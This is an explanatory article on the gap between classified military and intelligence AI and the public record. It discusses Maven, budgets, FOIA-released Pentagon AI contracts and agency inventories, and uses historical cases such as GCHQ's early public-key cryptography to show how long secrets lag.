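# Classified Military and Intelligence AI: How Far the Public Record Lags, and How to Forecast Despite It

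## What does it mean for the public record to lag behind a classified capability?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance imagery, find targets and plan operations. Governments classify much of this work, which means they restrict by law who may know about it. Everyone else depends on the public record, which is everything an outsider can check or cite about a programme, including official documents, contracts, court filings, satellite imagery, company statements and press reports. That record is incomplete and often late. The common assumption that secret military systems must be better than publicly known ones is a separate claim that needs its own evidence, though it may be true of some systems.

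On the night of 2 February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Later that month, in an unusually frank interview for Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, Schuyler Moore said that machine-learning algorithms had helped to narrow down the targets. Moore was chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. Two years later, the monitoring group Airwars and *The Independent* asked whether AI had played any part in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a Central Command spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI anywhere in the targeting process, and then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the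 85 that Moore had described.

A named official has said publicly that AI helped to pick targets that night, but nobody can say whether it helped to pick this one. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments, and in none of them did investigators look into the technology behind the choice of target. The government may never have written down some of what outsiders want to know, so secrecy may not be the reason for the gap.

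### Who gets to know

The basic American classification rules are in Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009 and which the White House's *21st Century Government* page reproduces. The order sets three levels according to the harm an official can reasonably expect from disclosure: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Weapons systems, military plans, intelligence methods and the capabilities of systems all qualify for classification, so most serious military AI projects could too. The official who classifies something must set a date for its declassification. The default is ten years and the ordinary maximum is 25, though exemptions can go beyond that. A memo classified in 2017, before anyone had built a chatbot of the present kind, would be declassified in 2027 under the default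 term.

Under the order, a leak does not declassify information, so an official may be unable to confirm what a newspaper has already printed. Officials may also classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if together they reveal something new.

To see classified information, a person needs a favourable eligibility decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need-to-know", meaning that the job requires that particular information. A Top Secret clearance therefore doesn't entitle someone who works on submarines to read about targeting software. Agencies divide the most sensitive material into compartments, each with its own list of approved people. The best-known example is probably the intelligence agencies' "sensitive compartmented information", which AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing, treats as a kind of special access programme.

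A special access programme (SAP) is a classified programme with stricter access limits than its classification level normally requires. Only a few top officials can create one. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules will not protect it. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) reserves SAPs for the department's most sensitive information on advanced systems, technologies and operations. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2013), SAPs vary in how secret they are. The department may admit that an "acknowledged" programme exists while hiding the details. The existence of an "unacknowledged" programme is itself classified. "Waived" programmes are the most sensitive and are exempt from the normal reports to Congress.

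The waiver comes from the U.S. Code's *10 USC 119*. The Secretary of Defense may leave information out of the usual reports if including it would harm national security, but must then give it to the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119* lists those committees as Armed Services and Appropriations in each chamber, plus their defence subcommittees. FAS puts the total at eight people. The number can be slightly higher because the U.S. Air Force's policy directive *AFPD16-7* (2017) also includes the committees' staff directors and extends to the intelligence committees. A related statute, the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*, creates a similar waiver for another class of restricted programmes.

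It would be easy to conclude that the eight know and everybody else guesses. But Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, and Adam Smith, its senior Democrat, both belong to that small group, and in March 2026 neither had a clear picture of how the military was using AI in its war with Iran. "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it," Rogers told the reporters of NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, adding that he was not looking for such detail because his plate was full. Smith wanted a good deal more information and said he would push for classified briefings. A right to be told about a programme is worth little to someone who doesn't ask, or whom nobody briefs. In September three senior Democratic senators, among them the ranking member of the Armed Services Committee, asked for inspectors general to examine reported AI failures,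 and IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) describes a letter that leaned on "public reports". (This is weaker evidence of ignorance than it looks, since senators writing for publication could hardly cite anything else.)

### Maven and the Impact Levels

The algorithms Moore described came from Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The early work was mostly on computer vision software that finds vehicles, buildings and people in drone and satellite imagery, because the military was collecting far more video than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner and left in 2018 after employees protested. The data company Palantir took its place.

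"Maven" refers to the whole programme, and the Maven Smart System is one of its products. The US military uses this Palantir-built software to combine intelligence, display the battlefield and help plan strikes. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. At Central Command in 2024, the system drew on 179 data sources. Vision models mark a possible target with a yellow box on a live feed. On one screen, the user can select the target, see which aircraft or weapons are nearby, compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike, and watch the result. Users can also question the system in ordinary English through large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Until 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, supplied these models.

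Maven's existence is public, though other details may be hidden, and officials now talk about the system quite freely. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, said that it had grown from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

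The Defense Department assigns each cloud computing environment an "Impact Level" based on how sensitive the data inside may be. Level 5 holds sensitive but unclassified data. The department's general-purpose chatbot site, GenAI.mil, runs there, and more than 1.3 million personnel had used it by May 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. Level 6 holds data up to Secret. DefenseScoop describes Level 7, which is above that, as being for top secret and other highly sensitive work, while Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* says only that it supports "highly restricted data".

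An Impact Level rates the security of the environment a model runs in, not the model's capability. A company that brings its model to level 7 has met strict security rules, but the model may be the same one the public can rent.

### Disclosure lag and capability lead

The disclosure lag is the time between when a capability first exists or is used and when the public has reliable knowledge of it. The capability lead is how far a secret system is ahead of the best openly known one, measured in years or in performance. The lead is negative when the secret system is behind.

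Dates make the difference plain. Suppose engineers finish a secret system in year C, the public reliably learns of it in year D, and an openly known system first matches it in year M. Then:

- disclosure lag = D − C
- capability lead = M − C

D and M are independent. D depends on when the public finds out, which a government may or may not control, while M depends on how fast everyone else is working. The four hypothetical systems below were all finished in 2020.

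| | Small lead | Large lead |
|---|---|---|
| Short lag | A document translator. Public in 2020, matched in 2020. Lag 0, lead 0. | A drone-swarm controller. Public in 2021 after a battle, matched in 2030. Lag 1, lead 10. |
| Long lag | A supply-planning program. Public in 2032, matched in 2021. Lag 12, lead 1. | A codebreaking machine. Public in 2032, matched in 2030. Lag 12, lead 10. |

Subtracting the lag from the lead gives the advantage that remains on the day of disclosure. The supply planner is a well-kept secret, and by the time it is disclosed, commercial software has been as good for eleven years, so the remaining advantage is minus eleven years. The swarm controller is publicly known for most of its life, but rivals still can't build one for nine years after they learn about it, so its remaining advantage is nine years. The figure for the codebreaking machine is minus two years,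 because the outside world matched it two years before learning that it existed.

A long lag in the public record does not by itself show that a classified capability is far ahead, because strict secrecy can hide mismanagement as well as protect an advantage. FAS recalls two SAPs that set off audits by the Inspector General: the A-12, a naval aircraft that the Pentagon abandoned after spending billions, and Timber Wind, a nuclear-powered rocket for missile defence whose existence was once classified. In 1991 the House Armed Services Committee concluded that the special access system was harming national security.

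### Five kinds of claim

A system doesn't have a single disclosure lag, because the public learns different things about it at different times. It helps to separate five claims that someone might make about a secret system:

1. It exists.
2. Someone used it.
3. It played a particular role.
4. It performs at a particular level.
5. It is better or worse than public systems.

Each claim is generally harder to establish than the one before, and good evidence for one provides little support for the next. For the 2024 strikes, the lag on the second claim was under a month because Moore told a reporter. For the strike that killed al-Rawi, the lag on the third claim had passed two years by March 2026 and had not ended.

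Officials sometimes confirm that they use AI without identifying the systems. During the Iran war, a Central Command spokesperson confirmed that the command uses "a variety of AI tools" but declined to name the tools or their makers, in a Bloomberg interview carried by Jewish World Review. Press accounts most often go wrong about the role a system played. After reports that planners had used Claude in the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro and then in the strikes on Iran, Defense One (2026) pointed out that the chatbot is only one part of the larger Maven system. An expert quoted by Al-Monitor (2026) called Maven "essentially an overlay" that combines information from many sources. It would be true that the military used Claude in the war whether the model suggested a course of action to a commander or helped with the paperwork for sharing intelligence with allies, a purpose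 for which CSIS lists an "LLM-powered policy library."

The public record also includes some performance figures. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told the conference that Harper covered that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, and spoke of "magic on the battlefield". That is about 340 targets a day, but it reflects the whole force, including its aircraft, missiles and people. It also comes without an error rate or any estimate of what the same force would have done with older software. CSIS cites a figure that is closer to a measurement. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's cell, which had more than 2,000. This still compares an exercise with a war, and it is mainly evidence about efficiency. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can drop below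 30% in desert terrain where the weather changes the landscape abruptly. These figures are compatible, because a system can be very fast and still be wrong most of the time in some places.

The fifth claim requires a fair test of the secret system and a public one on the same task. Outsiders can almost never run such a test, and insiders who can may not be free to publish the results. For example, the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of advanced AI models, so some of the best comparisons will be secret too.

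### Two keepers of secrets

Private companies hold AI models that they have not released, so AI doesn't fit very well with the usual picture of military secrecy, in which the government has the hidden technology and the public has the rest. The same June 2026 order encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release (earlier drafts had 90), according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). For at least that month, a company has a model that the public lacks, and without the voluntary arrangement the government might lack it too. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, observe that in the United States companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks.

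Corporate secrecy works differently, because Executive Order 13526 covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. A company's unreleased model ordinarily falls outside the order, so it has no default ten-year date for release, and no designated group of eight members of Congress is told about it. Unlike a spy agency, though, a company usually has a reason to end the secrecy, because it wants to sell its model.

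Anyone who says the military is "ahead" in AI has to specify whether they mean ahead of the openly known models or ahead of the commercial frontier, which is the most capable set of models that private companies have built, whether or not they have released them. A classified system could beat every openly known model and still trail the commercial frontier if some company is privately testing a better one.

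There are broadly three views about what the hidden part contains. One is that secret programmes are far ahead. This view draws support from the stated purpose of special access programmes (SAPs), which the Defense Department calls "key enablers" of lasting military advantage. A well-hidden lead would also leave no public evidence, so the lack of evidence is consistent with this view, but it is just as consistent with there being no lead.

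A second view is that secret programmes trail industry. Mazol complained at the September conference that the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, and that the secure computing it needs instead is specialised and very expensive. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the new deals for classified networks were "long overdue" and would give Pentagon staff the capabilities civilians already have. Her comment suggests that the Pentagon has no secret lead in chatbots, but does not rule out a lead in narrower fields, such as radar or signals interception.

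The third view is that the public record overstates what these systems do. Stanley was praising a system that his own office oversees, at an event where his colleague was making the case for a computing programme then before Congress. Companies also have reasons to impress, and CSIS notes that a 2023 Palantir demonstration, in which an analyst plans an operation by chatting with an AI assistant, showed features that the company was still planning. None of this makes the officials or the company wrong. But if they exaggerate, the systems do less than the record suggests, while people usually worry that they do more. An outsider who adds a margin for hidden capabilities to the public claims would then make the error larger.

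## What do official records show, and what do they leave out?

Official records about military AI show a lot about money, names and dates, but little about how well the technology works. They are by-products of other business. The Pentagon writes budget requests to get money from Congress and contracts to bind suppliers, and it doesn't have to explain performance to the public in either. Usually, a specific rule keeps that information out.

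### Budgets

The Pentagon asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. Of that, $350 billion is "mandatory" money, a one-time request outside the ordinary annual budget, and most of the spending openly labelled as AI is there. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) has three such lines. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.)

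- $46.0 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", which means computing centres, many of them government-owned, and containerised computers for use in the field.
- $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence".
- $0.5 billion extra for "pace-setting projects", which apply AI to intelligence reporting, cyber operations, manufacturing and maintenance.

The entire public description of AI-enabled deterrence is that the money "will accelerate disruptive capabilities" and that details are available at a higher classification. The amount is nearly five times the extra money for the pace-setting projects. Several other lines in the request carry the same classification note, but a reader can usually tell what they are for. For example, the $7.7 billion for a space-based radar pays for tracking aircraft from orbit.

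The deterrence line makes up about 5% of the three AI lines together. That figure doesn't measure how much military AI is secret, because the department's research budget also contains lines called "Classified Programs", each with a dollar figure and no description, and any of them could include AI.

Outsiders can see even less of intelligence spending. The government publishes one total for the National Intelligence Program, which funds agencies such as the CIA, and another for military intelligence. In fiscal 2024 these were $76.5 billion and $29.8 billion. The Director of National Intelligence gives no breakdown of the National Intelligence Program total, saying more detail could harm national security. Outsiders can't tell from the two totals whether AI received 1% of the combined sum (about $1 billion) or 10% (over $10 billion).

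Even the public figures are hard to use. The trade publication MeriTalk and DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* report different AI totals. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), a set of slides, gives figures for drones and autonomous systems but no separate total for AI.

| Request for 2027 | What it covers | Source |
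|---|---|---|
| Nearly $30 billion | AI supercomputers and the infrastructure to power them | DefenseScoop |
| $48.9 billion | The three lines labelled AI | Department of War, mandatory overview |
| $58.5 billion | AI and joint command and control, including the $46 billion | MeriTalk |
| $74.2 billion | Drones, defences against drones, and other autonomous systems | Department of War, budget slides |

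These figures can't be added up, because they overlap. They are also hard to rank by accuracy, partly because it is unclear what should count as AI. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, point out that AI is a general-purpose technology spread across many programmes. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for "autonomy and autonomous systems". That figure covered much besides the AI in those systems, and it left out the AI used to forecast repairs or automate office work.

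Congress may also not approve the money requested. The mandatory part depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, and in June Senate appropriators were already doubtful about another such defence bill (Novelly, *‘A terrible risk’*, 2026). By November Mike Rogers, the House Armed Services chairman, was saying that a $350 billion package is "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* would move nearly $69 billion of the requested sum into the regular budget, leaving around $281 billion without an obvious route through Congress. The computing centres behind the $46 billion, the largest AI figure in the public record, may therefore never be built.

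A large contract can also make a military capability look more advanced than it is. In 2018 the Army awarded Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets that use AI. Toh and Ayoub report that the work produced no effective prototype and that the Army has since reassigned the contract to the weapons company Anduril.

Some of the confusion comes from poor accounting rather than secrecy. Newsroom America reports that the Pentagon failed its ninth financial audit in November and hopes to pass one in 2028.

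### Inventories, auditors and inspectors

Most civilian agencies must publish an inventory of how they use AI. Executive Order 13960, which started the practice in 2020, exempts the Defense Department and agencies that do only intelligence work, so the public can't look up their uses of AI in the same way.

The Defense Department keeps its own AI inventories. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in 2022 that the first one listed 685 projects and left out classified ones. GAO recommended that the department make a plan with milestones for completing it. Toh and Ayoub write that the military's AI inventories are secret, though unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects as of 2023. The increase probably reflects real growth, but the number of projects is a poor measure of capability, since Maven and a program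 that schedules engine repairs would each count once.

GAO's auditors can see classified material but must leave it out of what they publish. The law also bars GAO from suing for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

The Pentagon's inspector general can look more closely at a single programme, and in 2022 published an evaluation of how officials monitored and managed Project Maven's contracts. The evaluation is useful for learning whether the office kept proper track of its suppliers, but much less so for learning how often the software mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher. The Secretary of Defense can also legally stop an inspector general's audit or investigation that requires access to operational plans or intelligence, but must judge that national security requires this and explain the decision to Congress. This power covers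 the kind of subject that the three senators raised in September, when they asked for an inquiry into reported AI failures.

### What a lawsuit brought out

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records, but the agency may withhold some information, including properly classified information and a company's confidential business information. A contract for military AI can contain a lot of both.

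In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It announced the deals but said little about their terms. The news site The Intercept sued for the documents, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, by Sam Biddle, appeared in September 2026, about fourteen months after the signings.

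Besides selling software, all four companies agreed in their contracts to exchange information with the Pentagon. The Pentagon could give them test datasets, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through simulated crises. Google would also brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. The companies were to forecast the risks of their own future models, which Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, called a conflict of interest.

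Later versions of the contracts added deliverables, but the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. An OpenAI amendment dated 27 February 2026, which covers classified networks, provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands. The government redacted everything under the amendment's "System Oversight" heading, so outsiders can tell that the contract has oversight terms, but not whether they are strict or trivial. The documents The Intercept has received on Google and xAI contain no such section. This is only weak evidence that those companies have no oversight terms, because the government had not yet handed over their agreements for classified networks.

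One of the released documents, an updated OpenAI contract labelled P00003, called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", one that would rarely turn down a military request. Whether this was the final contract is disputed. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had requested only final contracts and that none of the released papers was marked as a draft. A separate page, signed by both parties on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to a version of P00003. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed contract, but hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, told the reporters to disregard that. OpenAI says the document was an earlier draft, and that the Pentagon removed the clause after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon aide suggested there might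 have been a miscommunication.

OpenAI says in its denial that the Pentagon proposed the clause, so the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused. Whether OpenAI ever agreed to supply one is much less certain. The signed page doesn't settle the question, because two texts could have carried the same version number. The document may therefore not be the contract, even though the government released it in a court case and a government lawyer vouched for it. (The Intercept discloses that it is also suing OpenAI over copyright.)

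The public learned of these four deals immediately but did not learn their terms for fourteen months. The terms do not include a measure of how well the prototypes worked. Newer agreements may leave fewer records to request. When the Pentagon announced its deals for classified networks in May 2026, it did not say what it was paying each company, according to the Miami Herald, and an official said some of the formal contracts were still to come.

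### The Super Intelligence Office

Some official information is public only because an office chooses to post it. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in their correspondence, websites, reports and job titles. Under that order, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the Maven Smart System, became the Super Intelligence Office in November.

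A copy of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's website from 20 September names nine leaders, including Molly Solsbury, Maven's programme director, and describes seven pace-setting projects. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". By the last week of November, the redesigned site's leadership page listed only Cameron Stanley and his deputy, and the office had removed basic details about its priorities and structure, as Vincent found in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026). Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directed Maven. An anonymous source told Vincent that Solsbury, an Army colonel, no longer had the job and that several other senior posts were empty.

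The Pentagon says little has changed. The rebrand affects the name and not the mission, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), and Stanley said that existing programmes and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted under the new banner". Savan Kong, the department's first chief experience officer, told Vincent that reorganising is normal but that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". A former military official said that without transparency there was a real risk that the military would misuse AI.

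If the anonymous source is right about the vacancies, the shorter list of leaders may simply be more accurate. But that doesn't explain why the spokespeople would not say who ran Maven, or say that nobody did. An enemy would probably gain little from a name that had been on a public website two months earlier. The Pentagon was more willing to publicise the user numbers that Harper reported in September than to say who is responsible for the system.

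None of this required a classification rule, because the office had no evident duty to keep the page up. FOIA still applies, and the department's FOIA reading room has an organisation chart of the office from February 2025, so a request might eventually produce a newer one. The change of vocabulary also makes programmes harder to find. Analysts often search documents for a phrase, and anyone who searches only for "artificial intelligence" will now miss some programmes, so a drop in hits after September 2026 wouldn't mean that the Pentagon was doing less AI work.

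### The case that basic facts are missing

Toh and Ayoub argue that the Pentagon often hides even basic information from Congress and the public, including which types of AI systems it is adopting, how safe and effective they are, and whether their use complies with the laws of war. They add that the Pentagon may not know some of this itself, because many systems are proprietary and the companies may keep the data needed to check them. The Pentagon has also sharply cut back its work on testing major weapons and assessing risks to civilians, and FOIA requests can't uncover results from tests that were never run.

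The companies know their models but may not know what the military does with them. The Intercept reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war.

The Brennan Center's case is strongest on safety and effectiveness. It is weaker on the types of systems, because Toh and Ayoub could describe many of them in the same report from public documents and interviews. These include Maven, with a planned budget of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, the Air Force's AI-enabled drones meant to fly alongside crewed aircraft, forecast at $8.9 billion from 2025 to 2029, and several smaller programmes. But nobody can list the special access programmes whose existence is classified.

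*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026), a workshop paper from July, argues more broadly that when AI is used in statecraft (diplomacy, sanctions, crisis response and the use of force), "the most consequential deployments are the least visible". In its account, states have strategic reasons to conceal which tasks they give to AI and how they judge the results, while companies have commercial and contractual reasons not to discuss failures. These reasons grow stronger as the use becomes more sensitive.

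They support this with a survey of research papers. They screened 79,954 records by title and abstract, picked out 1,370 for closer examination, and ended with 12 papers about evaluating AI for foreign policy. They also checked 500 records that their filter would have excluded and found no clear misses. But zero misses in a random sample of 500 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of up to about 0.6%, or about 470 of the roughly 78,000 excluded records. Even so, the literature seems to be small.

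A lack of public research doesn't show that the most important systems are the most hidden, though, and that would be hard for outsiders to show because they can't see the hidden systems they would need to compare. Maven looks like a counterexample, since it is among the most consequential military software and also one of the best-documented programmes. The argument works better for results than for programmes, because the public knows Maven's name, maker, planned cost and number of users but very little about its errors.

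### The case for secrecy

President Obama's order on classification justifies withholding such information on the grounds that national defence requires some secrecy to protect citizens, institutions and relations with other countries. The argument is especially strong for AI, because a model's weakness can be easy to exploit once an enemy knows about it. If Airwars is right that Maven struggles in some desert conditions, knowing which ones would help an enemy. The error rates that would best inform the public are also among the facts most useful to an opponent.

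Facts that are harmless on their own can also become sensitive when combined. Josh Wallin, who studies AI at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned of this "aggregate" effect in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). This is presumably one reason officials redact a list of deliverables even when no single item on it seems dangerous.

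But the Pentagon admits it classifies badly. In a memo of October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction" that leads to incorrect classifications and delays the release of important information. An earlier notice to industry described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. Feinberg's remedy is a trial of AI tools to help classify information. Wallin agreed that over-classification is a real concern and thought the vast majority of information isn't so sensitive.

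Official records omit some information for legitimate reasons of secrecy and some because of official error. Outsiders can't tell which is which, since a blacked-out paragraph may cover a remarkable capability or a delivery schedule.

### China's procurement notices

American analysts have used public records to study China's military AI, roughly as the Pentagon fears others will do to the United States. China publishes little about its military budget beyond the total, but the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has to find suppliers, so it posts notices of what it wants to buy and who has won the work. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, examined more than 66,000 of the PLA's procurement records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. The contracts showed which uses the PLA was paying for, such as intelligence analysis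 and autonomous vehicles, and which companies were supplying them. The report estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

The method has limits similar to those of American contract records. Open notices leave out secret purchases, and a contract for a system doesn't prove that the system works. The spending estimate is therefore extrapolated from the purchases that the PLA was willing to advertise.

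Access has since become harder. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that China was restricting foreign access to a range of databases, including some with procurement documents, partly in response to American think-tank reports based on open Chinese sources. Some access remained, and in 2025 the same centre published *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, which used 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. The two studies covered different periods and gathered their records differently, so the rise from 343 to 2,857 is not reliable evidence of eightfold growth in Chinese military AI. A future fall would be just as ambiguous, since the PLA could be buying less AI or publishing fewer of its purchases.

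## How long did earlier secret technologies stay hidden, and how far ahead were they?

Governments have released enough about a few formerly secret technologies to show when each first worked and, sometimes, when the outside world matched it. These cases form a small reference class, a set of past cases that forecasters use to estimate how a new one will turn out. The table below gives the disclosure lag and capability lead for five of them, both counted from the date the technology first worked.

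| | First working | Public rediscovery or equivalent | Official disclosure | Disclosure lag | Capability lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography (GCHQ, Britain) | 1973 | 1977 | 1997 | 24 years | 3 years 4 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis (IBM and the NSA) | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | 1994, by IBM | 20 years or more | 16 years or more |
| Corona spy satellites (United States) | 1960 | No clear date | 1995 | 35 years | Unclear |
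| F-117 stealth aircraft (United States) | 1983 | 1990s at the earliest, by a CIA forecast | 1988 | 5 years | 7 years or more |
| Stuxnet, a sabotage program (probably the United States and Israel) | 2007 | Unknown | None | 3 years | Unknown |

Some of these entries involve judgement. The F-117's lag is counted from when the Air Force declared the aircraft operational, but counting from its first flight in 1981 would make the lag seven years. No government has admitted responsibility for Stuxnet, so its lag ends when private researchers found it. The Corona dates are the commonly published ones for the first recovery of film from orbit and the order that declassified the programme. Civilian satellite pictures became sharper gradually over decades, so there is no single year when they matched Corona's.

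### Public-key cryptography

Before the 1970s, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange encrypted messages, and armed forces found it difficult to distribute keys. James Ellis worked on the problem at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and later described his work in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. Everyone, including Ellis, thought it obvious that the two sides needed a shared secret, so nobody had a reason to look for an alternative. Then he found a 1944 Bell Telephone report that described an odd way to protect phone calls. The person receiving the call adds noise to the line and then subtracts it, which only they can do because only they know what the noise was. This works because the receiver takes part in the encryption. Ellis wondered in bed one night whether ordinary encrypted messages could work the same way, and he says the proof took him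 only a few minutes.

His proof, dated January 1970, uses three enormous look-up tables. An eavesdropper may have copies of all three.

1. The receiver picks a secret random number, looks it up in one table, and sends the result to the sender.
2. The sender uses that result and the message to look up an entry in another table, and sends the entry back.
3. The receiver uses the entry and the secret number to look up the original message in the last table.

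If the tables are large and random enough, nobody can work backwards to the message without the secret number. But tables that large would be impossible to build. Ellis thought he was weak at number theory and left the practical version to others.

Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. The receiver chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends only their product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N, and sends back the remainder. Using small primes for illustration, if P = 5 and Q = 7, then N = 35. To send the message 12, the sender divides 12³⁵ by 35 and sends the remainder, 3.

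To decrypt it, the receiver needs two more numbers, P′ and Q′. P′ is a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by P and divided by Q − 1. Here P′ is 5, because 5 × 5 = 25, which leaves 1 when divided by 6. Swapping P and Q in the same rule gives Q′, which is 3, because 7 × 3 = 21, which leaves 1 when divided by 4. The receiver then raises the encrypted message, 3, to each of these powers. The first result, 3⁵ = 243, leaves 5 when divided by 7, and the second, 3³ = 27, leaves 2 when divided by 5. The only number below 35 that leaves both remainders is 12, the original message.

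This works because raising a number to the power Q, where Q is prime, doesn't change its remainder on division by Q (Fermat's little theorem). That remainder is therefore the same as if the sender had raised the message only to the power P, and P′ undoes that. An eavesdropper sees 35 and 3 but needs the factors of 35, which are 5 and 7. Anyone can factor 35, but factoring the product of two very large primes is extremely hard.

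In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described what became the RSA algorithm. It is nearly the same as Cocks's method, except that the receiver can choose the power to which the sender raises the message. Ellis calls Cocks's version a special case of RSA.

GCHQ's lead depends on which part of the subject one measures:

- **The idea that it was possible.** Ellis proved it in January 1970, and Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested it publicly in the first half of 1976. The lead was about six years.
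- **The factoring method.** From Cocks in November 1973 to RSA in April 1977 is three years and four months.
- **Key exchange.** Malcolm Williamson of GCHQ found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. They start from a public number, each raises it to a secret power, and they swap the results. Each then raises what they received to their own secret power, and both arrive at the same number. Williamson wrote this up in August 1976, and Diffie and Hellman published it in November. He had thought of it much earlier than he wrote it up, but after his first scheme of January 1974, so the lead was somewhere between three months and three years.
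- **Knapsack encryption.** Ralph Merkle and Hellman presented this different approach in October 1977. GCHQ had not thought of it, so it had no lead here, although Ellis notes that knapsack schemes turned out to be weak.

A secret group can be first to invent something and still be behind in using it. Schneier argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British also failed to see that their invention could be used to manage keys and sign documents digitally. He seems to be wrong about keys, since Ellis starts from the burden of managing them. But Ellis doesn't mention digital signatures, which are now among the main uses of the technology.

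The public learned all this in December 1997. On the 16th, the cryptographer Matt Blaze sent a mailing list a message titled *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, which pointed readers to Ellis's paper on the website of GCHQ's security arm. The lag for Cocks's method was 24 years. Subtracting that from the lead gives a remaining advantage of about minus 21 years, so for most of that time GCHQ was keeping secret a method that had already been published elsewhere. Diffie has accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

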